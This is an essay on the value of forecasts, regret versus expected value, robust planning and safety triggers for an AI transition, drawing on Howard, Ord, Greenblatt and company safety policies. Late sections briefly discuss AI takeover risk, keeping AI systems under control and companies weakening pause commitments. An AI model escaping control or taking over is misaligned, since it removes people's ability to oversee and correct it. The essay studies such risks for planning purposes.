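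The engineer Ronald Howard turned this idea into a calculation in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Communications engineers already had a theory of information, but it was based only on probabilities. If you are as likely to lose all your money on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either is equally informative under that theory. Howard wanted a measure that also depended on how the event would affect you. His *value of information* is how much the expected result of a decision improves if you have a forecast before deciding.

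### A worked case

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance of a technological transition within ten years. If the transition comes and the country isn't ready, it will lose £100 billion. Preparing costs £10 billion and cuts the loss to £40 billion.

With nothing but the 20% to go on, the government compares the expected costs of its two options:

- Do nothing: $0.2 \times 100 = 20$
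- Prepare: $10 + 0.2 \times 40 = 18$

So it should prepare, but only just. To find the tipping point, let $p$ be the chance of the transition and set the two costs equal:

$$100p = 10 + 40p$$

This gives $p = 1/6$, or about 17%. Above that, preparing is cheaper on average.

Now suppose a clairvoyant offers to say whether the transition will come. In the 20% of cases where it will, the government prepares and pays $10 + 40 = 50$. In the other 80% it does nothing and pays nothing. Its expected cost is

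$$0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 0 = 10$$

which is 8 less than before. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 8, all of which comes from the cases where the government would have prepared for nothing. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the ideal engine of physics textbooks, which sets a limit for real ones. If an institute asks for 9 to study the transition, the government can refuse before reading the proposal.

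Real forecasters are less reliable. Anna issues a warning in 60% of the cases where the transition is coming and in 30% of those where it isn't. If 20 of 100 countries in the same position will have a transition, she warns 12 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. So she warns 36 countries, and 12 of them, or a third, will have a transition. Of the 64 she doesn't warn, 8, or an eighth, will have one.

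| What Anna does | How often | Chance of transition | Cost of preparing | Cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 36% | 33.3% | $10 + 13.3 = 23.3$ | 33.3 |
| Doesn't warn | 64% | 12.5% | $10 + 5 = 15$ | 12.5 |

The government should prepare if she warns and do nothing if she doesn't. Its expected cost is then

$$0.36 \times 23.3 + 0.64 \times 12.5 = 8.4 + 8 = 16.4$$

and Anna's forecast is worth $18 - 16.4 = 1.6$.

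Among the 100 countries, Ben warns in 10 of the 20 true cases (50%) and 36 of the 80 false ones (45%). If he warns, the chance rises to $10/46$, or 21.7%, and if he doesn't, it falls to $10/54$, or 18.5%. Both are above the tipping point, so the government prepares either way, pays 18 on average, and gains nothing from asking him.

The same steps work for any number of options. Let $C(a)$ be the cost of action $a$, and $F$ what the forecaster says. The value of the forecast is

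$$V = \min_a E[C(a)] - E\left[\min_a E[C(a) \mid F]\right]$$

In the first term, the decision maker has to choose one action without the forecast. In the second, she chooses the best action for each thing the forecaster might say, and we average over those. (These are only averages. A government that couldn't survive a loss of 100 should give that outcome extra weight, and prepare at a lower probability than 1 in 6.)

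### Why "hard to predict" doesn't mean "not worth predicting"

Two-thirds of Anna's warnings are false alarms, and she misses 8 transitions out of 20. If we turn her warnings into calibrated probabilities and score them, her skill is only about 6%. She still provides a fifth of the value of perfect foresight, though most people would look at her record and say that the transition is unpredictable. Ben also has some skill, about 0.2%, but the government can't use it.

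Another government might be able to use Ben's forecast. If preparing cost it 12 instead of 10, the tipping point would be 20%, between Ben's two probabilities, and the forecast would be worth about 0.5. So a forecast's worth depends on who will use it and what they can do.

The table shows how the value changes if the government starts with a different estimate of the chance and everything else stays the same.

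| Initial chance of transition | Value of perfect foresight | Value of Anna's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 6 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 |

Anna is most useful at the tipping point, where the government has no reason to prefer either option. If the probability is below about 9% or above about 26%, nothing she says would change its decision.

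Higher stakes don't always make a forecast more valuable. If every cost were ten times as large, Anna's forecast would be worth 16. But if only the losses grew, to 1,000 for an unprepared country and 400 for a prepared one, while preparing still cost 10, the tipping point would fall to 1 in 60. The government should then prepare even if Anna doesn't warn it, so her forecast would be worth nothing. A forecast is also worthless if there is no useful way to prepare.

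The government's initial 20% was itself a forecast. A ministry that assumed the transition wouldn't happen would have done nothing, at an expected cost of 20. Learning that the chance is 20% would lead it to prepare, which would reduce its expected cost by 2. That is more than Anna's warnings save afterwards, even though a forecaster who says 20% every time has no skill.

A forecast's value also depends on which uncertainty it reduces. In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Finding out its own costs in advance would add 1/96 to that profit, while finding out the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, even though its range is only twice as wide, because the company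 can use it to decide whether it wins the contract.

The government may likewise gain more from investigating how well its preparations would work than from investigating the date. Suppose the preparations are equally likely to prevent the whole loss or to cut it only to 80, which gives the average remaining loss of 40 that we assumed. If engineers can find out which, the government prepares in the first case, at an expected cost of 10, and does nothing in the second, at an expected cost of 20. The average is 15, so the engineers' work is worth 3, nearly twice as much as Anna's forecast.

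### Knowing what will come but not when

The essayist Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee what technology will do, but that this knowledge is largely useless to anyone starting a company. He begins with a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab. Gwern finds that the lab's researchers were remarkably accurate and foresaw much of ordinary life in the 2000s, including pocket computers, but hardly any of the people in the book became rich from it. The company General Magic had almost the same vision in 1989, but Apple and Google made the fortunes nearly two decades later.

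In his account, a founder who launches too early fails because some component is still too expensive or too weak. One who waits for proof is too late, because optimists keep trying an attractive idea and one of them will happen to launch at the right moment. Researchers won't tell her when that moment is, since few want to announce that their field should shut down for twenty years. She can't simply invest in the idea, either. Even if she had known in 2000 that the founder of the leading social network would be worth ten billion dollars by 2010, she couldn't have bought shares in Facebook, which didn't exist yet and then stayed private for years. When there are companies to invest in, she could easily pick the wrong one, since only three of the 272 car companies that existed in 1909 came out on top.

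I think Gwern is mostly right about founders, but his main evidence that forecasters get the outcome right comes from a famous laboratory he chose after its ideas had succeeded.

But his argument depends on a founder having to act in the right year, when being five years early may be as bad as being wrong. The government in the worked case only has to be ready before the transition comes. Our calculation didn't use the year, and preparing is worth just as much whether the transition comes in year two or year nine. So a forecast that is useless to a founder can still be valuable to a government.

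This reply works only if preparations last. Suppose they consist of a medicine that costs 10 and spoils after two years. Staying ready for the whole decade would cost up to 50 but save only $0.2 \times 60 = 12$ on average. The government would need to know roughly when the transition was coming, which would put it in much the same position as the founder.

Gwern grants that forecasts without dates help people who can try more than once. If each launch has a 5% chance of returning thirty times its cost, a founder who can afford only one will probably lose her savings, while a fund that backs a hundred can expect to get back 1.5 times what it spends. Gwern suggests that investors return to good ideas that have failed, perhaps after two and a half years, then five, then ten. He also thinks research agencies can use a steady trend, such as the falling cost of computing, to see which other components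 are lagging and work on those.

### Do the stakes grow faster than skill declines?

A different objection concerns how far ahead we can forecast. In 2025 David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote a chapter on forecasting the far future for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection about the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. According to one response, *Bridging Data and Humanity*, they argue that incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics make it very hard to forecast decades or centuries ahead. Another response, *When Decay Meets Stakes*, takes their central challenge to be that what we learn in one setting often doesn't carry over to another, so we can't safely link short forecasts into a long one. It cites Vivalt's earlier finding that the results of aid programmes in one place are a limited guide to their results elsewhere.

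*When Decay Meets Stakes* replies that distant forecasts may still matter most if the stakes grow faster than skill declines. In its simplest model, skill at a horizon of $h$ years is $e^{-kh}$, where $k$ is roughly the fraction lost each year, and the stakes grow as $e^{gh}$. The importance of a forecast is their product:

$$e^{(g-k)h}$$

If stakes grow by 3% a year and forecasting skill falls by 2% a year, a forecast for a century ahead matters 2.7 times as much as one for today. If skill falls by 5% a year instead, it matters only 0.14 times as much. When stakes grow only in proportion to the horizon, the decline in skill eventually outweighs the growth in stakes, whatever the rates are. If skill falls by 5% a year, the product of stakes and skill is largest twenty years ahead.

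We can get a very rough idea of $k$ from the old forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored. Between 10 and 25 years ahead, the nuclear experts lost about 2% of their skill a year, and the border forecasters lost between 6% and 7%. If stakes grow at 3% a year, the model implies that we should care more about distant forecasts of nuclear weapons and less about distant forecasts of borders. The samples are far too small for these rates to be reliable, but they suggest that how much we should care about distant forecasts depends on the subject.

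A friend of the author objected that a long chain of likely steps is unlikely to hold as a whole. The essay responds that the steps often share causes, so the chain may be more reliable than it looks. That's correct, but shared causes don't make a long chain reliable. The essay also admits that if the most important events are the hardest to forecast, its model overstates the value of forecasting them.

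A bigger problem is that a forecast's value isn't its skill multiplied by the stakes. Ben has a little skill, but his forecast would still be worth nothing if we multiplied every cost in the worked case by a million. A very distant forecast with a trace of skill may also be worth nothing. Before paying for it, we need to find a decision that it could change.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* looks at actions instead of forecasts. It compares spending a million dollars on health programmes, which might save about 333 lives now, with spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction. The second option is better only if its effects last. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that some later event will undo an improvement, or would have brought it about anyway, the improvement makes a difference for a thousand years on average, even if humanity survives for millions.

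Tarsney finds that the case for prioritising the distant future looks robust if we simply maximise expected value. But under some plausible assumptions, it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, such as those from settling other star systems, and many people are unwilling to base their choices on those. He also notes that nobody has a good set of forecasts for more than a century ahead, so we can't measure forecasting skill over the periods that are most disputed.

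We don't have to settle any of this for a transition that may come within ten or twenty years. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six methods on ten economic variables from many countries. Some simple methods were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, although which one worked depended on the kind of variable. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily skilful, and their ranges can be very wide that far ahead. But anyone comparing a probability with a tipping point needs the probability to be calibrated, and these results show that this is sometimes possible 25 years ahead.

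### Forecasts that nobody uses

A forecast has no value to a minister who doesn't read it. Even people who promote forecasting see a gap between making forecasts and using them in government. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* observes that every policy proposal is a prediction, and calls for a conversation about how to bring better methods into government.

Suppose the government follows Anna's advice half the time, and otherwise prepares as it would have without her. Her forecast is then worth $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$. A perfect forecast would be worth the same if the government followed it one time in ten, since $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$. If officials usually don't read Anna's warnings, she may do more good by spending a month with those who could use them than by spending it on her model.

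It would also help if the forecaster asked the officials, before she starts, what they would do with and without a warning from her. If the answers are the same, she can skip the forecast. If they differ, she can ask for them in writing, which makes the forecast harder to ignore later. This seems a better response to neglect than giving up on forecasting, but it won't work on a minister who has already decided what to do and wants a forecast only to justify it.

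### Harm from false precision

So far no forecast has been worth less than nothing, because a decision maker who understands a bad forecast can ignore it. One who misunderstands it can do worse than if she had never heard it. Suppose the government takes Ben at his word, and prepares only when he warns. It pays 10 for preparations in 46% of cases, loses 40 in the 10% where he correctly warns of a transition, and loses 100 in the 10% where he misses one:

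$$0.46 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 100 = 18.6$$

Without Ben's forecast, it would have paid 18. The forecast lowers the payoff by 0.6 only for someone who doesn't know how weak it is.

The public reading of *AI 2027* shows how this can happen with a date. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, so both thought the events would more likely than not come after 2027. But someone who took the title as a sharp prediction, as many news outlets did, might neglect all work whose benefits would come after 2027. She might also relax if 2027 ended quietly, when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought much of the danger still lay ahead. If she then decided that such forecasters are always wrong, she would be less likely to listen to their next warning, however good it was.

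Defenders of the title can argue that it is prudent to warn people about a dangerous possibility even when it is less likely than not, and that a story set in a particular year gets more attention than a probability distribution. Attention does matter, since a forecast is worth nothing if nobody reads it, but it is only useful if people come away believing roughly what the forecasters believe. Ord suggests telling policy makers that leading forecasters can't rule out the event before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That takes hardly any longer to say than "2027" and gives people a range.

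Publication can also do harm by changing the event itself. The theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision maker, which goes back to I. J. Good, assumes that gathering the information doesn't affect the outcome, as *The Value of Knowledge* explains. If you test your last match by striking it, you learn that it worked, but you no longer have a match. Similarly, a company that reads that its rivals are close to a breakthrough may cut corners to get there first. In the worked case, each percentage point that publication adds to the chance of the transition costs the government about 0.67. If publishing Anna's forecast raised the chance from 20% to 23%, the harm would outweigh the benefit. (It could also frighten companies into being more careful, and then it would be worth more than 1.6.)

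These are good reasons to state forecasts as ranges, and occasionally to show them only to the people who need them, but not to give up forecasting. A government that refuses to estimate the chance of an event still has to decide whether to prepare for it.

### When to stop forecasting and prepare

A graduate student commenting on *Value of Information*, an online introduction to the concept, thought the concept was mostly useful, in a problem like choosing a career, for deciding when to stop gathering information. The clearest time to stop is when no result we could plausibly get would change the decision. A government that already puts the chance at 50% should prepare whatever Anna says, so it should spend the money for her study on the preparations instead.

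It should also stop when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the value of the forecast. Suppose the 20% chance is spread evenly over the ten years, at two percentage points a year, and the government does nothing until Anna has finished. If she needs a year, there is a 2% chance that the transition comes first, while the country is unprepared. This reduces the value of her forecast from 1.6 to 1.0. If she needs three years, the value is −0.2, and the government would do better to prepare at once without asking her. It can often avoid this choice by starting the slowest or cheapest preparations while she works.

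The student also pointed out that in choosing a career, it is probably harder to work out what the options are than to pick one. The same may be true of preparing for a new technology. The calculation takes the options as given, but somebody may be able to find a better one. Suppose an engineer finds a way to cut the price of preparing from 10 to 5. The expected cost of preparing then falls from 18 to 13, which is three times the saving from Anna's forecast. The tipping point falls to 1 in 12, or about 8%. Since the chance is 12.5% even when Anna doesn't warn, the government should now prepare whether or not she does, and it no longer needs her forecast.

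The government might need her again later. If the preparations wear out after ten years and cost far more to replace, it will have to decide whether to renew them, and by then it may be close to the tipping point again.

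## Choosing a plan when the forecast stays wide

Even the best available forecast may leave a planner with a range of thirty years. In *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord describes two mistakes that people in government often make in response. Some treat the uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date suits them, as long as some expert finds it credible. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others decide to wait until the uncertainty clears. Waiting can be worthwhile if a better forecast will arrive in time. But Ord expects this uncertainty to last until the transition has nearly begun, when only hurried and clumsy responses will be possible.

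Ord returned to the volcano example in an interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). If the volcano may erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there would be no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. But it may not erupt for ten years, and then people would wish they had started digging. The town should therefore do both, if it has the resources.

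### Three plans and three arrival dates

Often it can't. Suppose a country has one budget to prepare for a technological transition. It could make a crash effort, spending everything on measures that work within two years. It could choose a slow build, training specialists and founding institutions that will be very useful in a decade. Or it could do a mixture. The table gives each plan points for the harm it would prevent if the transition came early, in the middle or late, and the last three columns compare the plans in different ways. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

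| Plan | Early (20%) | Middle (50%) | Late (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash effort | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Slow build | 0 | 40 | 90 | 47 | 60 | 0 |
| Mixture | 40 | 35 | 45 | 39 | 45 | 35 |

The expected value of the slow build is

$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 90 = 47$$

which is the highest of the three. A planner who chooses it for this reason assumes that her probabilities are good enough to act on, and that preventing 90 points of harm is exactly twice as good as preventing 45. She also accepts that in one case out of five her plan will achieve nothing.

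The *regret* of a plan in a particular future is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. If the transition comes late, the slow build scores 90 and the mixture 45, so the mixture has a regret of 45. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the mixture. A planner can use this rule even if she has no probabilities. But she would still choose the mixture if the chance of an early arrival were one in a million, and would then give up about 20 points on average.

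The mixture also has the best worst case, since it never scores below 35. Someone who chooses it for that reason is planning as if an enemy will see her plan and then pick the arrival date that hurts her most. That makes sense in a war, but no enemy picks the date when a technology arrives.

Oddly, minimising regret can also make the choice between two plans depend on another plan that nobody would choose. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth plan that scores −10, 0 and 110. The slow build has a higher expected value and a smaller largest regret, so nobody would choose the new plan. But the new plan raises the best possible score for a late arrival from 90 to 110. The mixture's largest regret therefore rises to 65, while the slow build's stays at 60, so a planner who minimises regret should switch from the mixture to the slow build.

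Choosing by expected value avoids these problems, but the choice can depend on probabilities that people dispute. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, the crash effort, previously the worst plan, narrowly becomes the best, scoring 41 against 39.5 for the mixture and 30 for the slow build.

She may not need to know the chances precisely. Suppose she keeps the chances of a middle and a late arrival in a ratio of five to three, and varies only the chance of an early one. The slow build has the highest expected value when that chance is below a third, the mixture when it is between a third and about 45%, and the crash effort when it is higher. Two advisers who put the chance at 5% and 30% should therefore both recommend the slow build.

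### Testing a plan against many futures

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They described a way to plan for the distant future without first agreeing on probabilities, which people now call *robust decision making*. A robust plan is one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may be best in none. In outline, a planner looks for one like this:

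1. List the possible plans, the facts that are uncertain, and how to measure success.
2. Use a computer model to work out how each plan does in thousands of futures, each with a different combination of those facts.
3. Choose a plan that comes close to the best in most of these futures, and find the ones where it does badly.
4. Work out what the bad futures have in common, and change the plan to do better in them.
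5. Repeat this until further changes stop helping. Then ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another plan to be better.

Planners consider probabilities only at the end, so two ministers who would never agree on the chance of an early transition can still agree that the slow build fails if the transition is early, and look for a way to fix that plan.

For example, they might add an emergency plan. Suppose keeping it ready lowers the score by 5 points whatever happens, but it prevents 35 points of harm if the transition comes early. The slow build then scores 30, 35 and 85. With the original chances, its expected value rises from 47 to 49, and its largest regret falls from 60 to 30. It is now the best plan by both standards, so the ministers no longer need to decide which standard is right.

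Lempert, Popper and Bankes found something similar in their example of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Policies fixed at the start did badly in many futures. Better results came from a policy that set a pollution target but relaxed it if it became too expensive to meet.

The method's weak point is its model. If the model leaves out governments, so do all thousand simulated futures, however thorough the search looks. A planner who forgets this may feel safer than she is. She also can't simulate a discovery that nobody has thought of yet.

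### Is it a mistake to minimise regret?

Lempert and his colleagues measured plans' performance partly by regret. But Ord lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, instead of one that maximises impact, as a mistake people make about AI.

Ord and the RAND researchers mean partly different things by regret. Ord is thinking of someone who avoids a five-year project because she dreads finding out in the third year that AI has made it pointless. If that happened, she would feel like a "chump", he says, but that wouldn't show that she had been wrong to start. If the project had a 20% chance of coming too late, and was otherwise ten times as useful as anything else she could do, she would be right to start it. The RAND researchers use regret to mean a difference between two numbers in a table, regardless of how anyone feels.

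By Ord's standard the country should still prefer the slow build to the mixture, but by the standard of least regret it should prefer the mixture. His view is most convincing when many people are making separate choices, because some projects will fail and others will succeed. A country with only one chance to prepare can't average its results this way, but it can still use expected value if it gives disaster a low enough score. If being caught unprepared is bad enough to count as −40 instead of 0, the slow build's expected value falls to 39, the same as the mixture's.

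A defender of robust plans can reply that nobody knows which probabilities to use. For AGI, the starting assumptions we considered earlier gave chances over twenty years ranging from 2% to 57%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping AI systems under control, has argued against giving such wide ranges too much weight. He was criticising a stricter rule, under which people give a range of probabilities and act only if the action looks good across the whole range. He says that a range wide enough to include every plausible belief would run nearly from 0 to 1, so hardly any action would pass, and it isn't clear what the person should do instead. He thinks people do better in practice by acting on their best estimates, while allowing for errors in their models and being wary of actions that could go badly wrong.

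This objection is weaker against the RAND method, because a robust plan only has to do acceptably in many futures, not well in all of them. But in the method's last step, the planner still has to judge how likely the bad futures are. So it seems best to use the method to find and repair plans, and then use rough probabilities to choose among those that remain.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The emergency plan works only if people can still change course once they know more. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is difficult. When a technology is new, we can easily change it, but we can't foresee which changes we will need. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a town council could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but hardly anyone foresaw why it might want to. By 1960 the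 traffic was obvious, but thousands of people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

Collingridge put little hope in better forecasts and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. For instance, an electricity company that is unsure of future demand could build several small power stations in sequence instead of a single large one. The small stations may produce slightly more expensive electricity, but the company can stop building if demand turns out lower than expected.

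His dilemma describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. People sometimes foresee what a technology will do long before it is common, as the researchers at the Media Lab did with pocket computers. Governments also sometimes correct mistakes late, as they did by removing lead from petrol, although motorists had been burning it for half a century and a great many people had already breathed it.

The dilemma is probably worse for a sudden take-off. In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that people had slow cars before fast ones, and few cars before many, so they could learn from the early accidents. If AI made five years of progress in one, we would skip the weaker systems whose failures might have taught us what to regulate. We would have very little time to act once we could see the problem.

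### Ord's advice for early and late arrival

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. He thinks governments, universities and charities should do much more of this. But he suspects that the people who already work on AI risk do plenty, and that some have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. (One reader disagreed, and complained that most research on problems other than controlling AI never asks how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.)

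He also asks what the world would be like if transformative AI came in 2035. The United States would have a different president, who may not be well known now. The leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt when a bubble burst. China might be making its own advanced chips, partly because American export controls gave it a reason to. Unemployment might have made voters much more supportive of regulation. Someone who takes this possibility seriously should be slower to tailor her plans to the people now in charge, or to compromise her principles to please them. She should also be more open to ideas that have no chance today, and can spend less time on the daily news about AI.

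Many of the most useful projects, such as founding a field of research, building an organisation or changing career, take five years or more. Ord's example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to be planned, sold to a publisher, written, printed and read widely enough to matter. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless after that arrival, its expected value is still 80% of what it would otherwise have been. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

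In general, if AI has a chance $p$ of arriving before a long project pays off, the project is better than a quick one when it would be more than

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as useful. For Ord's one in five, that is 1.25 times. If $p$ is 50%, it is twice. Ord adds that work done now may count for more because few people are doing it yet. If that doubles the value of the quick project, the long one has to be 2.5 times as useful for him, and four times as useful for someone who puts $p$ at 50%. His own guess is that if a person's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after she allows for all this.

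The relevant date is when the AI will exist, not when companies could have built it. If a treaty delays the AI beyond 2035 even though the technology is ready, a researcher looking for a fundamentally new way to make AI safe still gets the extra years.

No one person has to prepare for every plausible date, as long as someone is working on each. Someone with a job at a leading AI company can concentrate on the next two years while a student prepares for the 2040s, even if they agree about every probability.

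### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

Greenblatt agreed in a comment on Ord's essay that forecasts should be wide, but thought most people should still focus on AI arriving soon. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Such automation would probably come before the transformative AI that Ord forecasts, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.

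His main argument was about leverage, meaning how much good a person's work does if AI arrives at a particular time. Few people are preparing for an early arrival, and it is easier to prepare for a world that resembles the present one. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. And he thinks work aimed at early arrival is more likely to remain useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI comes early.

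We can show this in the table by changing the scores and leaving the chances alone. If every score for an early arrival doubles, the crash effort's expected value rises to 42 and the mixture's to 47, while the slow build stays at 47. Someone who still gives early arrival only a 20% chance could then reasonably choose the mixture. Two people who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree about the plan, and more forecasting wouldn't settle their disagreement.

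Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note published two months before Ord's essay, questioned this argument. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, people who want to reduce the risks can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. But governments will probably be doing more by then, which may leave less for others to do.

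In the note, Forethought also estimates that a future in which humans keep control would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a very early transition makes it more likely that a few people seize power. At the upper figure, someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy makers may well manage this, but that donors often won't, because it is hard to spend billions usefully in a year or two. For work on improving the future once a takeover has been avoided, it favours planning for dates more than ten years away.

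Greenblatt said the objection he found most sympathetic, though he didn't accept it, was based on this last kind of work. The estimates on both sides are largely guesses, so they can't show that everyone should plan around one date, but they give a person a reason to ask what she in particular could achieve by 2027 that she couldn't by 2035.

### Plans with triggers

A country can begin the slow build now and decide in advance to start the crash effort if a certain signpost appears. A *trigger* is a signpost with an action attached. It partly gets around Collingridge's dilemma, because people agree on the action while they can still influence the technology and carry it out once the technology's effects are clearer.

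The large AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

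The trigger worked as it should, because OpenAI had named the threshold in advance and acted before it was certain that the model had reached it. Acting on the trigger didn't stop the project, and OpenAI began releasing a restricted version two days later. Whether the restrictions were strong enough is a separate question.

Anthropic changed its commitment instead. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

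A serious argument for this change is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous technology at nearly the same time, from companies that care less about safety. But the promise was most valuable in a close race, when hardly any company has a large enough lead to pause without losing first place. Outsiders whose plans relied on the pause now have to make new ones.

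### How triggers fail

Greenblatt describes another case in which a company weakened its policy just as the policy was about to apply. He thinks companies should publish such policies partly so that other people can comment on them and press for better ones, which they can't do if the policy changes at the last minute. He thinks we should count such a change as somewhat bad unless the company explains it well, though he doesn't say companies should never make one. A company could reduce the problem by promising several months' notice before any weakening takes effect.

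A trigger can also come too late. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and the capability that makes it necessary doubles every four months. The capability will double three times in that year, so the company has to start building when it is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If AI begins to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to two months, the company should have started at one-sixty-fourth. A trigger that seemed cautious at first may give no useful warning in a sudden take-off.

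Setting the trigger very low has a drawback too, because it will then go off when nothing is wrong. People who have been through several false alarms may ignore the real one or raise the threshold.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a threshold has been reached, because the test has stopped working or the wording is vague. If the company that would have to pay for the response also makes the judgment, it will be tempted to decide that the threshold hasn't been reached. An outside evaluator would help, provided the company can't dismiss it for giving an unwelcome answer.

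The emergency plan we added to the slow build shows how much this matters. It cost 5 points and prevented 35 if the transition came early, which we gave a 20% chance. If officials notice the signpost and act in time in a fraction $q$ of those cases, the plan pays for itself on average only when

$$0.2 \times 35 \times q > 5$$

so it has to work at least 71% of the time. When it fails, the country is slightly worse off than if it had never had an emergency plan, and it may have neglected other precautions because it thought it had one. An occasional rehearsal would probably be money well spent.

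Rivals who won't act alone might agree on a shared trigger, but each must be able to check what the other does. Such checks may be feasible. Ord recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, they sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks most people who say an AI agreement would be impossible to verify have spent less than a day thinking about it.

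Most proposed triggers are for AI arriving early, but a planner can also set them for a late arrival. A foundation that spends most of its money on emergency measures could decide now to move half the money to ten-year projects if certain milestones haven't appeared by 2032. Otherwise it may spend the next twenty years preparing for AI to arrive within two years.
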